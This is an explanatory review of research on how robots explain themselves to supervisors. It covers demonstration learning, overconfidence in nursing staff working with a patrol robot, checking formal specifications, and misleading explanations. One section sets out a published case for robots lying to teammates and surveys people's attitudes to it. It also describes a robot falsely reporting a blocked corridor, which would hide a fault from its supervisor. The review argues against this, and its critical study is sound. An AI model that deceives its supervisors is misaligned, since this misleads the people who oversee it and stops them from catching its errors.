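The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes that the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …).

Each φ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, and θ is the weight of that feature in the reward function. β is how carefully the person attended to the feature. When β is close to 0, the demonstration contains almost no information about θ. The robot therefore uses a low β for the laptop in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones. For the other features, it does the reverse.

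Twelve people tried this with a real arm. The researchers reminded everyone of all four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person gave corrections after three kinds of request:

- **No guidance:** the robot only asked for more demonstrations.
- **Rollout:** the robot first carried out the task as it currently understood it.
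- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers then measured how much the corrections improved the reward function the robot learned, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best.

| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and its differences from the other two requests were statistically significant. But the robot adjusted β only after an explanation, because the other requests gave no grounds for assuming what people were attending to. Without the adjustment, the corrections that followed an explanation made the robot slightly worse (−0.017), much like the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three sets of corrections, the differences between them were no longer significant.

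There is little evidence that the explanation improved the corrections themselves. It mostly helped the robot interpret them. People who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop concentrated on the laptop and became less consistent about everything else. A robot that gave equal weight to every part of the movement would also have learned from those inconsistent corrections.

With the rollout, people had to work out the problem for themselves, and they often focused on the wrong feature. Even so, five people preferred the rollout, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. Some found it easier to adjust a path they had just seen than to act on a description. Workload did not differ significantly between the kinds of request, probably because people had to move the same arm the same number of times. A robot could combine the rollout and the explanation by showing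 its current path and naming the part it is unsure about.

The researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature. In normal use, the robot would sometimes name the wrong one. People would then focus on a feature the robot had already learned, and the robot would discount what they showed it about the real problem.

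## Do supervisors know how well they understand a robot?

Supervisors who don't understand a robot can ask it a question or watch it more closely, but they have no reason to if they think they already understand it. Short experiments are a poor way to study this problem, because people's confidence can keep changing long after the first explanation.

### Five weeks with a patrol robot

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed the nursing staff of a rehabilitation unit for five weeks as they worked with an autonomous robot. Most of the patients were elderly. The robot patrolled their rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it found someone lying on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Staff scheduled the patrols, dealt with the alerts and helped the robot when it got stuck, but they didn't steer it.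 It travelled more than 78 kilometres and entered 7,656 rooms. (This is the real counterpart of the hospital robot in the simulated conversations that Gebellí and colleagues used to test personalised explanations.)

Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part. They answered a questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, again right after it, and then once a week. Because of shifts and holidays, only about 15 people completed each round, for a total of 105 questionnaires. Each one asked for an overall rating of understanding and covered six topics, with three questions on each:

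- **Objective understanding:** a multiple-choice question with five options, such as what the robot does after it finds a closed door.
- **Subjective understanding:** a rating from 1 to 7 of how sure the person was of their answer.
- **Source:** whether they knew the answer from the tutorial, from using the robot, from an "explain me more" button in the app, from a colleague or by guessing.

The researchers converted both kinds of understanding to a scale from 0 to 1. They compared how the two scores changed rather than how high they were, because getting half the answers right is not equivalent to giving a rating in the middle of the scale.

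They also separated the topics each person had a way to learn about from the topics they didn't. For instance, staff could find out what to do with a blocked robot by working near it, but they had to press the button for an explanation to learn how the robot recognises a closed door (it finds no path into the room). If people who never pressed the button became surer of their answer about the door, their extra confidence couldn't have come from the robot's explanation.

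Nineteen people answered the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial.

| Topics | Objective, before | Objective, after | Subjective, before | Subjective, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Not covered | 0.24 | 0.30 (possibly chance) | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial made people more confident even about topics it hadn't covered, though they still answered questions on those topics only slightly better than the 0.20 expected from guessing. They improved on the topics it did cover, but both questions about those topics in the published questionnaire ask what happens when someone presses the "I handle it" button. Unless this is a misprint, the improvement shows only that people learned one fact.

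Over the following weeks, subjective understanding seemed to rise while objective understanding hardly changed. But the differences between people with up to a week's experience and those with at least a month's could be due to chance. The results were clearer when the researchers looked at how many hours people had been logged in to the app.

| Topics | Correlation of hours with subjective understanding | Correlation of hours with objective understanding |
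|---|---|---|
| Possible to learn | 0.62 | 0.10 (possibly chance) |
| Not possible to learn | 0.30 | −0.40 |

People who had used the system longer were more confident on every topic. They did not reliably do better on the topics they could have learned about, and they did worse on the others. Gebellí and colleagues think this is because the robot sometimes works differently from what people intuitively expect, and nothing corrects their guess. Someone who thinks the robot looks for a door handle could see a hundred correct alerts without finding out that it doesn't. Many people with middling confidence in an answer said they had guessed it.

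The negative correlation is less certain than the rest. It comes from 67 questionnaires by at most 31 people, so many of the answers are not independent. Anyone who asked for the relevant explanation also moved into the other category, so the people who remained may have been less curious. The rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy is more convincing, because it also appeared when the same 19 people were compared before and after the tutorial.

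In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots*, a 2024 proposal for this kind of study, the researchers (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues) had predicted that people would overestimate their understanding at first and become more realistic with time. Instead, the staff initially rated their understanding at about 2 out of 7. Most had never used the system, so they probably realized how little they understood it. They became more confident, and eventually overconfident, as they grew familiar with it.

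### From "what" to "why"

Some things are also harder than others to learn by watching. In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) spent two years observing scientists who used a remote rover to explore the Atacama Desert in Chile. They found that the causes of breakdowns in common ground, the shared understanding people need to work together, changed with the rover's autonomy. When the rover had little autonomy, the scientists often lacked the context to tell what it was doing. When it made more decisions by itself, they had more trouble working out why it had made them.

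A status display that shows only the robot's location may be enough for a supervisor who chooses its every turn. If an upgrade lets the robot choose its own route, the supervisor may have new questions that the same display doesn't answer.

Missing reasons may also be harder to notice than missing facts. Supervisors will usually realize that they don't know where the robot is. But if they don't know why it turned, they can easily think of a plausible reason and never check it, much like the nursing staff who guessed how the robot detects doors.

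### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how deeply they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their study, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required this knowledge, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later researchers found it in experts too.

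Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four likely causes. All of them could affect a robot's supervisor:

- **People overestimate what they will remember.** A diagram of the robot's policy seems clear while it is on the screen, but the supervisor may not be able to reconstruct it later.
- **Knowing the names of parts feels like knowing how they work.** A supervisor may know that the robot has a laser sensor and a route planner without knowing how either affects its choices.
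- **It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete.** People know whether they can name a country's capital, but there is no such obvious test for understanding how a robot chooses a route.
- **People seldom have to explain complex things.** They therefore have few chances to discover what they don't know.

People may also mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, nursing staff who handle alerts every day may feel they understand the robot because they are good at using the app.

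Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations can produce this illusion. Participants saw loan applications and a program's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Coloured shading then showed how much each detail, such as the borrower's credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding at several points. The study included 107 people who took part online and another 40 who did a slightly shorter version with a researcher present.

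| When people rated their understanding | Online (out of 7) | With a researcher (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting eight of its answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got an average of 2.7 of the eight predictions right and the other group 2.9, when guessing would give about 1.9. Taking the test didn't make either group less confident, but seeing their results did. Describing the program reliably lowered confidence ratings only when a researcher was present, perhaps because those participants put more effort into the description.

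The explanations may have improved accuracy as well as confidence. The experiment couldn't measure this because nobody took the prediction test before seeing them. The online group had also spent more time with the program by the second rating, which could account for some of the increase.

Still, true explanations of single cases could mislead people about the whole system. If a supervisor hears that the inspection robot took the walkway because the corridor pipes were hot, they may conclude that it always avoids hot pipes. But the robot loses 90 points in the corridor, so it would go past the pipes if a closure made the walkway route 100 metres long. The supervisor could get this case wrong while feeling well informed.

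People's understanding can also improve without their ratings rising. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites work in which explanations that showed a system's inner workings improved objective understanding but did not significantly change subjective understanding. Closed-loop teaching likewise improved people's predictions of the delivery robot without raising their ratings.

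Many studies measure only how people rate their own understanding and trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised both ratings, and people whose understanding rating rose more also tended to report a larger gain in trust. That link may partly reflect how generously people rate things in general.

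### Checking a robot's rules

Overconfidence matters most when a person has to approve a robot's behaviour in advance. Engineers sometimes describe what a robot may do in a formal specification, a set of exact logical rules that its plans must satisfy. Because every symbol has a definite meaning, researchers often claim that people can read and check these rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, but none had tested them on anyone except its own authors.

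Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check specifications for a simulated robot playing capture the flag. The robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They did this 30 times and rated their confidence each time.

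On average, participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. The researchers suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

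A supervisor of the inspection robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the robot's rules require it to reach the valve within 20 minutes and stay off wet grating. The supervisor pictures it taking the dry walkway and approves the rules. But they would also allow it to drive past pipes hot enough to damage its camera. To check the rules properly, the supervisor has to look for the worst plan they allow.

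Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (by 0.09 standard deviations), too small a difference for their confidence to help much in spotting errors. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, although people with more familiarity tended to score somewhat higher. Participants preferred rules in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no reliable difference to accuracy, so here too preferences were a poor guide to how well an explanation worked.

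In the follow-up study *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Before approving a specification, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three routes that followed the rules and won. Before rejecting one, they had to draw a route that followed the rules and lost. One of these two groups could save only routes that actually followed the rules.

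| Group | Correct answers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work nearly doubled the time but made no reliable difference to accuracy. No group was reliably more confident when right than when wrong. Participants now had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%, and their scores are not directly comparable with the lower ones in the earlier experiment. The researchers left out people who gave up, leaving about 15 per group, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from the extra work.

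When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules. This suggests that they understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, but took these as evidence that no losing route existed. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by finding losing routes that follow the rules and showing them to the person.

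These experiments show that a person can have the complete rules in front of them, feel confident, and still be wrong about what the rules allow. The experiments used a simple game, and most participants were new to formal rules, so the results don't show how often trained engineers would approve a faulty robot.

### What field studies add

The nursing staff differed from people in a typical experiment in ways that affect how they learn. They had five weeks to form habits. The robot's daily patrol hours didn't fall much in that time, and it soon became part of the routine. Staff could also ignore the "explain me more" button, while laboratory participants usually see every explanation the researchers want to test.

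A real workplace also has turnover. Temporary staff arrived during the holidays and needed another tutorial. This can change a team's average even when nobody forgets anything. If ten people have an average score of 0.6 and four of them leave, to be replaced by newcomers who score 0.2, the average falls to

(6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.44.

A single training session at the start would do little to help newcomers, so a workplace robot needs some way to keep explaining itself.

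The stakes were also higher in the rehabilitation unit, where an alert could mean that a patient had fallen. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, a participant lost 67 cents of bonus for a wrong answer. The researchers note that real failures would bring much heavier penalties, which might make people more careful.

But a field study like this can't show which explanation caused a change. All the staff had the same robot and app, and no comparison group went without explanations. The staff could learn from the tutorial, the robot, the button or each other, and answering the questionnaire every week may have made them think harder about the robot. People who spent more hours logged in may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The rover study has a similar problem, because the scientists gained experience over the same two years that the rover gained autonomy.

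In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) ran an experiment to test an idea that came from the field. They built software that stood in for a robot and gave people feedback on their plans before the robot carried them out. People who used it formed more accurate mental models of what the robot could do and performed better on an exploration task. They also felt more effective, so subjective and objective measures improved together in this experiment.

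Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving the explanation to one shift at a time. If each shift's predictions improved only after that shift got the explanation, the explanation would be the likely cause. Staff on different shifts might tell each other what they had learned, which would make the effect look smaller.

### Testing predictions instead of asking for ratings

Supervisors' ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence that an explanation worked. Judged by ratings alone, the patrol robot's tutorial would seem to have taught people about features it never covered. A prediction test before and after the explanation is a better measure.

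For the inspection robot, one question could describe hot pipes and the usual 70-metre walkway, and another the same pipes and a 100-metre walkway. Someone who has learned only that the robot avoids heat will get the second question wrong. For a robot that works under formal rules, the test should include rules that look sensible but allow something harmful, since people mistakenly approved these most often.

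A short test can't measure one person's understanding very precisely. With six questions and five options each, about one in ten people who guessed every answer would get at least three right. A short test works better for comparing explanations across a group, or as a regular check that builds a record for each supervisor.

Asking for confidence alongside each prediction makes the test more useful. Suppose Ana and Ben each make ten predictions.

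| Supervisor | Correct predictions | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 80% | 78% |
| Ben | 6 | 85% | 40% |

Ana and Ben predict the robot equally well, but Ben is much better at recognising when he might be wrong. He can ask the robot or watch it in those cases, while Ana usually can't tell when she needs to. Most people in the capture-the-flag experiment were, like Ana, poor at recognising when they might be wrong.

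Supervisors should also see the correct answers, because the loan experiment suggests that taking a test may not lower their confidence unless they find out how they did. Gebellí and colleagues warn that people who suddenly discover that they understand a robot less well than they thought may become frustrated, distrust the robot or stop using it. Testing supervisors early, before they become overconfident, might make this less of a shock.

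Ratings are still worth collecting, because how well supervisors think they understand a robot may affect whether they trust it and whether they ask it questions. If supervisors' ratings rise after an explanation but their predictions don't improve, the designer should change the explanation.

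## Can an explanation suit the listener and still mislead?

An explanation can suit the supervisor and still leave them worse at predicting the robot. It may make the robot's plan look best without correcting the supervisor's other false beliefs, or by giving them a new one. It may also cite a reason that played no part in the robot's decision.

### Leaving things out

The smallest complete explanation corrects only the beliefs that make the current plan look wrong. Suppose Ana doesn't know about the penalty for passing hot pipework, or that the inspection robot must stay off the walkway in high winds. On a calm Monday, the robot takes the walkway and tells her about the pipework penalty. It leaves out the wind rule because the rule doesn't affect Monday's plan. On Tuesday the pipes are still hot but the wind is high, so the robot avoids the walkway. Ana will probably expect it to take the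 walkway again, because she still doesn't know the wind rule.

| Day | Model | Points lost in the corridor | Points lost on the walkway | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The robot's | 90 | 70 | Walkway |
| Monday | Ana's, after the explanation | 90 | 70 | Walkway |
| Tuesday | The robot's | 90 | Not allowed | Corridor |
| Tuesday | Ana's | 90 | 70 | Walkway |

Ana expects the robot to use the walkway again, so she sends a maintenance crew into the corridor, where they meet the robot. Everything the robot told her was true, but she would have predicted Tuesday's route correctly without its explanation. She would have been right for the wrong reason, because she had thought the penalty for using the corridor was only 40 points.

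Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations "lies by omission", because a robot may keep them short by relying on a person's false beliefs, as in the Fetch example. But they use the word "lie" only for information that the robot knows to be false.

The robot could reduce the problem by checking its explanation against the tasks already on its schedule. If it worked out what Ana would predict for Tuesday, it would find the mistake and add the wind rule. This requires one more correction, and it can't prevent her from making wrong predictions about tasks that nobody has planned yet.

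### Saying something untrue

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* notes that if corrections didn't have to agree with the robot's own model, the robot could give explanations it knows are untrue, which would sometimes be shorter than the true ones.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescuer taking a roundabout path through an earthquake-damaged building. A teammate with the old map asks why, because it shows a direct route through a door on the left. Rubble has blocked that route and others, and the path makes sense only to someone who knows about all the blockages. But the rescuer could also explain the path with a single false statement, that the door itself is blocked. A robot that only tried to minimise the number of corrections to the teammate's map would choose the false statement.

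The researchers asked 147 people online what they thought of this and two other ways to mislead a teammate.

| What the searcher does | How people responded |
|---|---|
| Falsely reports that an area has been searched, so that the teammate goes elsewhere | Split into two camps, for and against |
| Falsely says that a door is blocked, to explain a path | More favourable |
| Blocks the teammate's way, so that they have to unlock a door the searcher needs | Mixed when the teammate was human, about 60% in favour when it was a robot |

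One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the last imagined misleading a robot. When the victim was human, people's overall judgements were similar whether a person or a robot did the misleading. They were more accepting when the victim was a robot, with about 60% approving of the false statement about the door. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, support for this lie disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

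The survey gives little support to robots that mislead their supervisors, since respondents most clearly approved of lies told to robots. The questions were also leading, because they asked whether the untrue information was fine "since" it improved the team's performance or explained the path more effectively. Respondents therefore had to assume that the lie would work. Nobody in the study was lied to. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a later survey of almost 500 people, whose acceptance also depended on the kind of lie.

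### Should a robot be allowed to mislead its team?

The case for letting a robot mislead its teammates is that rescue teams have little time and poor radio links, and a quicker search could save lives. The robot may also know more than its teammates and be better at working out what to do. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such deception to medicine, where an ancient Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from patients in case bad news makes them worse. Placebos can relieve symptoms even though they contain no active drug. On a utilitarian view, which judges an act by its consequences, a lie that helps the team is justified.

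The researchers also give reasons to doubt the argument. It works only if the robot is competent and can be sure what its lie will lead to. Patients who don't know the truth can't properly consent, and in the 2004 case of Chester v Afshar, a court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a risk of only 1% to 2%. Placebos depend on trust, which falls as people learn that doctors use them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm", and it could be worse with a robot that works with the same people for years. Doctors are also supposed to restore the patient's independence, an aim that most relationships between people and machines lack.

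For a supervisor, there is the further problem that they will use the false belief for other decisions. If the robot reports that it has searched an area and then breaks down on the way there, nobody will go back to look for victims. Even a small risk can cancel the benefit. Suppose a false statement saves 10 seconds of explanation, but one in 500 leads somebody to avoid a door they needed, which costs two hours. The average loss is

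7,200 / 500 = 14.4 seconds,

so the lies waste more time than they save. The robot can easily count the seconds saved, but it has much less information about what people will do with the false belief.

A supervisor also has to catch the robot's mistakes. If the inspection robot has a position fault, it may turn away from the valve. A true report of its estimated position would reveal the fault. But a robot that selects whatever statement makes its plan seem right might say that the corridor is blocked, and the supervisor would stop worrying just when they should step in. This can happen without any intent to harm, because the plan does look best according to the robot's own model.

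There may also be a short explanation that is true. In the earthquake example, the rescuer could say that the left and right sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved, even though the survey told them that the rescuer hadn't used this fact to choose the path. The explanation gives the teammate accurate information about the building, but not about how the rescuer chose the path.

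### Explanations written after the event

Many robots now explain themselves using a large language model. The software records what the robot sensed and did. When someone asks a question, a program puts the relevant records into a prompt, often with a description of the robot's rules, and the language model writes the answer. If a neural network controls the robot, there may be no readable rules to include, so some researchers train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's choices, and then explain the simpler model instead.

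These explanations can be fluent and well suited to the listener without naming the real cause. Suppose the inspection robot took the walkway on a night when its records show that the corridor pipes were hot and the lights were off. "The corridor was too dark for my camera" sounds as reasonable as "The pipes were too hot", and the process that writes the explanation doesn't check which fact changed the route. More records may not help. If the platform runs hot only at night, every detour in the log will have happened in the dark, so the log won't show whether heat or darkness was the cause.

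*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* describes this difference using the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. The first step is seeing, or noticing what tends to happen together. The second is doing, or predicting what will happen if someone deliberately changes something. The third is imagining what would have happened if things had been different. A log contains only what someone could have seen, but a question such as "Why the walkway and not the corridor?" is about what would have happened otherwise.

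*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method of this kind and states that the method can't guarantee its explanations describe the actual decision process. It argues that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People often predict their pets' behaviour correctly from rough ideas about what the animals want. This is a fair defence for someone who wants to know roughly what a household robot is doing. It is weaker for a supervisor, who most needs an explanation when the robot does something unusual, because a model that imitates the robot's typical behaviour is probably least accurate then.

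### Changing the cause to test the reason

To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, a researcher can change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the robot behaves differently. This would be the result for the detour:

| Pipes | Lights | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Off | Walkway (the original trip) |
| Hot | On | Walkway |
| Cold | Off | Corridor |

Turning on the lights makes no difference, so darkness did not cause the detour. Cooling the pipes does make a difference, so heat did.

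The test can miss a cause if another cause is enough by itself to produce the same choice. If scaffolding had also blocked the corridor, the robot would have taken the walkway even if the pipes had been cold, and the heat would have seemed irrelevant. The researcher would have to remove both obstacles together to see any change. If the robot's choices are partly random, the researcher also has to repeat each version many times and compare how often the robot takes each route. Most of this has to happen in simulation, where the researcher can recreate the same moment exactly.

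### Computing the reason from the decision rules

Software can run this kind of test automatically if it has access to the robot's decision rules. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) do this in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* for robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the robot works through from left to right. Some branches stop as soon as one step fails, while others try each option until one works.

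The software saves the result of every step and every change in the variables the robot tracks. It also builds a causal model, a diagram of what affects what, from the structure of the tree and the designer's knowledge of the surroundings. When someone asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the software goes back to that moment and changes one earlier variable at a time. It works out what would have followed from each change and keeps the changes that would have produced the alternative.

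In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The person gets it wrong, and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't show the sequence again. The software answers that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This gives the caregiver both the cause of the decision and the frustration level at which it would change.

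Love and colleagues go through the search step by step for a small tree whose first check fails. For the inspection robot, this could be a check that the corridor is cool. The software has four possible changes to try.

| Change | What happens to the check | Would it have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| The tree never starts | It doesn't run | No |
| The branch containing the check never starts | It doesn't run | No |
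| The robot skips the check | It doesn't run | No |
| The corridor is cool | It runs | Yes |

Only the last change gives the result the person asked about, so the explanation is that the check failed because the corridor was hot. The person can then ask why the corridor was hot, and the software can repeat the search further back in time. If no single change had worked, the software would have tried two at once to handle causes that are each sufficient.

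To test the method, the researchers changed one variable at the start of a simulation, found the first point where the robot behaved differently, and asked the software to explain the difference. The explanation should include the variable they had changed. In 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, the change affected the robot's behaviour 687 times, and the software included the changed variable in its explanation every time. It also did so in all 196 cases in a larger simulation of the memory exercise, taking about half a second on average. The researchers report that it was faster and more accurate than a language model.

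However, these tests gave the software a correct causal model of the simulation, and a real designer may leave something out. If the model has no link between heat and the route, the search can't identify heat as a cause. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same decision. The list of reasons can be long, averaging about ten in the memory exercise and reaching as many as 37. Some reasons are true but not very helpful, such as that a step ran because the branch above it ran. The software would still have to choose the reasons the listener needs, and the study didn't involve any users.

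An explanation can also accurately report the robot's reason for a decision when that reason is based on a mistake. The frustration level is the robot's estimate, and the person may not be frustrated. Reporting it is still useful, because a caregiver who sees that the person is calm can tell that the estimate is wrong. The scouting robot's sensor readings similarly helped people catch its mistakes. If a language model had instead written that the person seemed tired, the caregiver would have had no reason to check the frustration estimate.

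### A car that displays the concepts it uses

A neural network doesn't have a tree of readable steps, but engineers can build it so that part of its reasoning has to pass through concepts people understand. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes one such method, CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published in September 2026. They inserted a module into the middle of the network that plans the car's path. The module converts the network's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the network has to use these concepts to choose the path, and the car displays them to the person inside.

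The displayed concepts are therefore tied to the network's decision. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, who works at Motional and helped to develop the method, contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language that are easy to understand but may not be accurate. According to Tomov, CW-Net's driving ability differed from that of leading alternatives by less than 1%.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and its supervisor reasonably assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display pointed to the real problem, because it showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no such vehicle.

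In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planning network wasn't taking the cyclist into account. A separate emergency system was braking the car. The safety driver became more careful around cyclists after learning this. MIT News reports that the explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour on a private track and significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas.

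The cyclist test also shows that the display covers only the network's decisions. The emergency system braked without using the network's concepts, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. A supervisor therefore needs to know which part of the car is in control.

The concepts may also carry information that their names don't suggest. In March 2026, MIT News reported on a problem called information leakage, in which a network that is supposed to rely on named concepts uses other information as well. Small differences in the score for "close to cyclist" could carry information about a wet road. The concept would still affect the decision, but the person reading the display would misunderstand what the score meant. Engineers could look for this by changing the score slightly and checking whether the car reacts in a way unrelated to cyclists.

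### What people do when an explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people react to wrong explanations from a self-driving car. They showed 232 people simulated drives, seen through the windscreen, with explanations on the dashboard and read aloud. Each person saw nine scenes. Each scene had three versions, in which the car drove identically and correctly but gave different explanations. In the first, the explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, the car gave the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it also named the wrong action, announcing that it was merging right when it was slowing down.

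| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort in relying on the car (out of 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (out of 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. When the car announced the wrong action, people's confidence in its driving fell further if that action would have caused an accident.

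In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, people rated the driving lower when only the explanations had changed. This surprised the researchers, but it may have been reasonable. If the system that drives the car also produces the explanation, calling a pedestrian a cyclist suggests that the car can't tell them apart and might make a worse mistake next time. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the error is much weaker evidence about the driving. The participants couldn't tell which was true. Unreliable explanations could therefore lead people to reject a reliable robot they should be using.

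The participants could also see the road, so they could easily spot the errors, especially after watching each scene three times with different explanations. Most were young, with an average age of about 24, and they rated videos without having to take over a real car. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which the errors were harder to spot. Non-experts tended to miss them, and believed the system even when its explanations were wrong.

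A supervisor who sees only a dot on a screen is probably more like the people in that earlier study. If the inspection robot says it took a detour because of scaffolding, they can't look down the corridor to check. A company that runs such robots could test a sample of the explanations by replaying the robot's decisions in simulation without the stated cause, rather than relying on supervisors to notice the errors.
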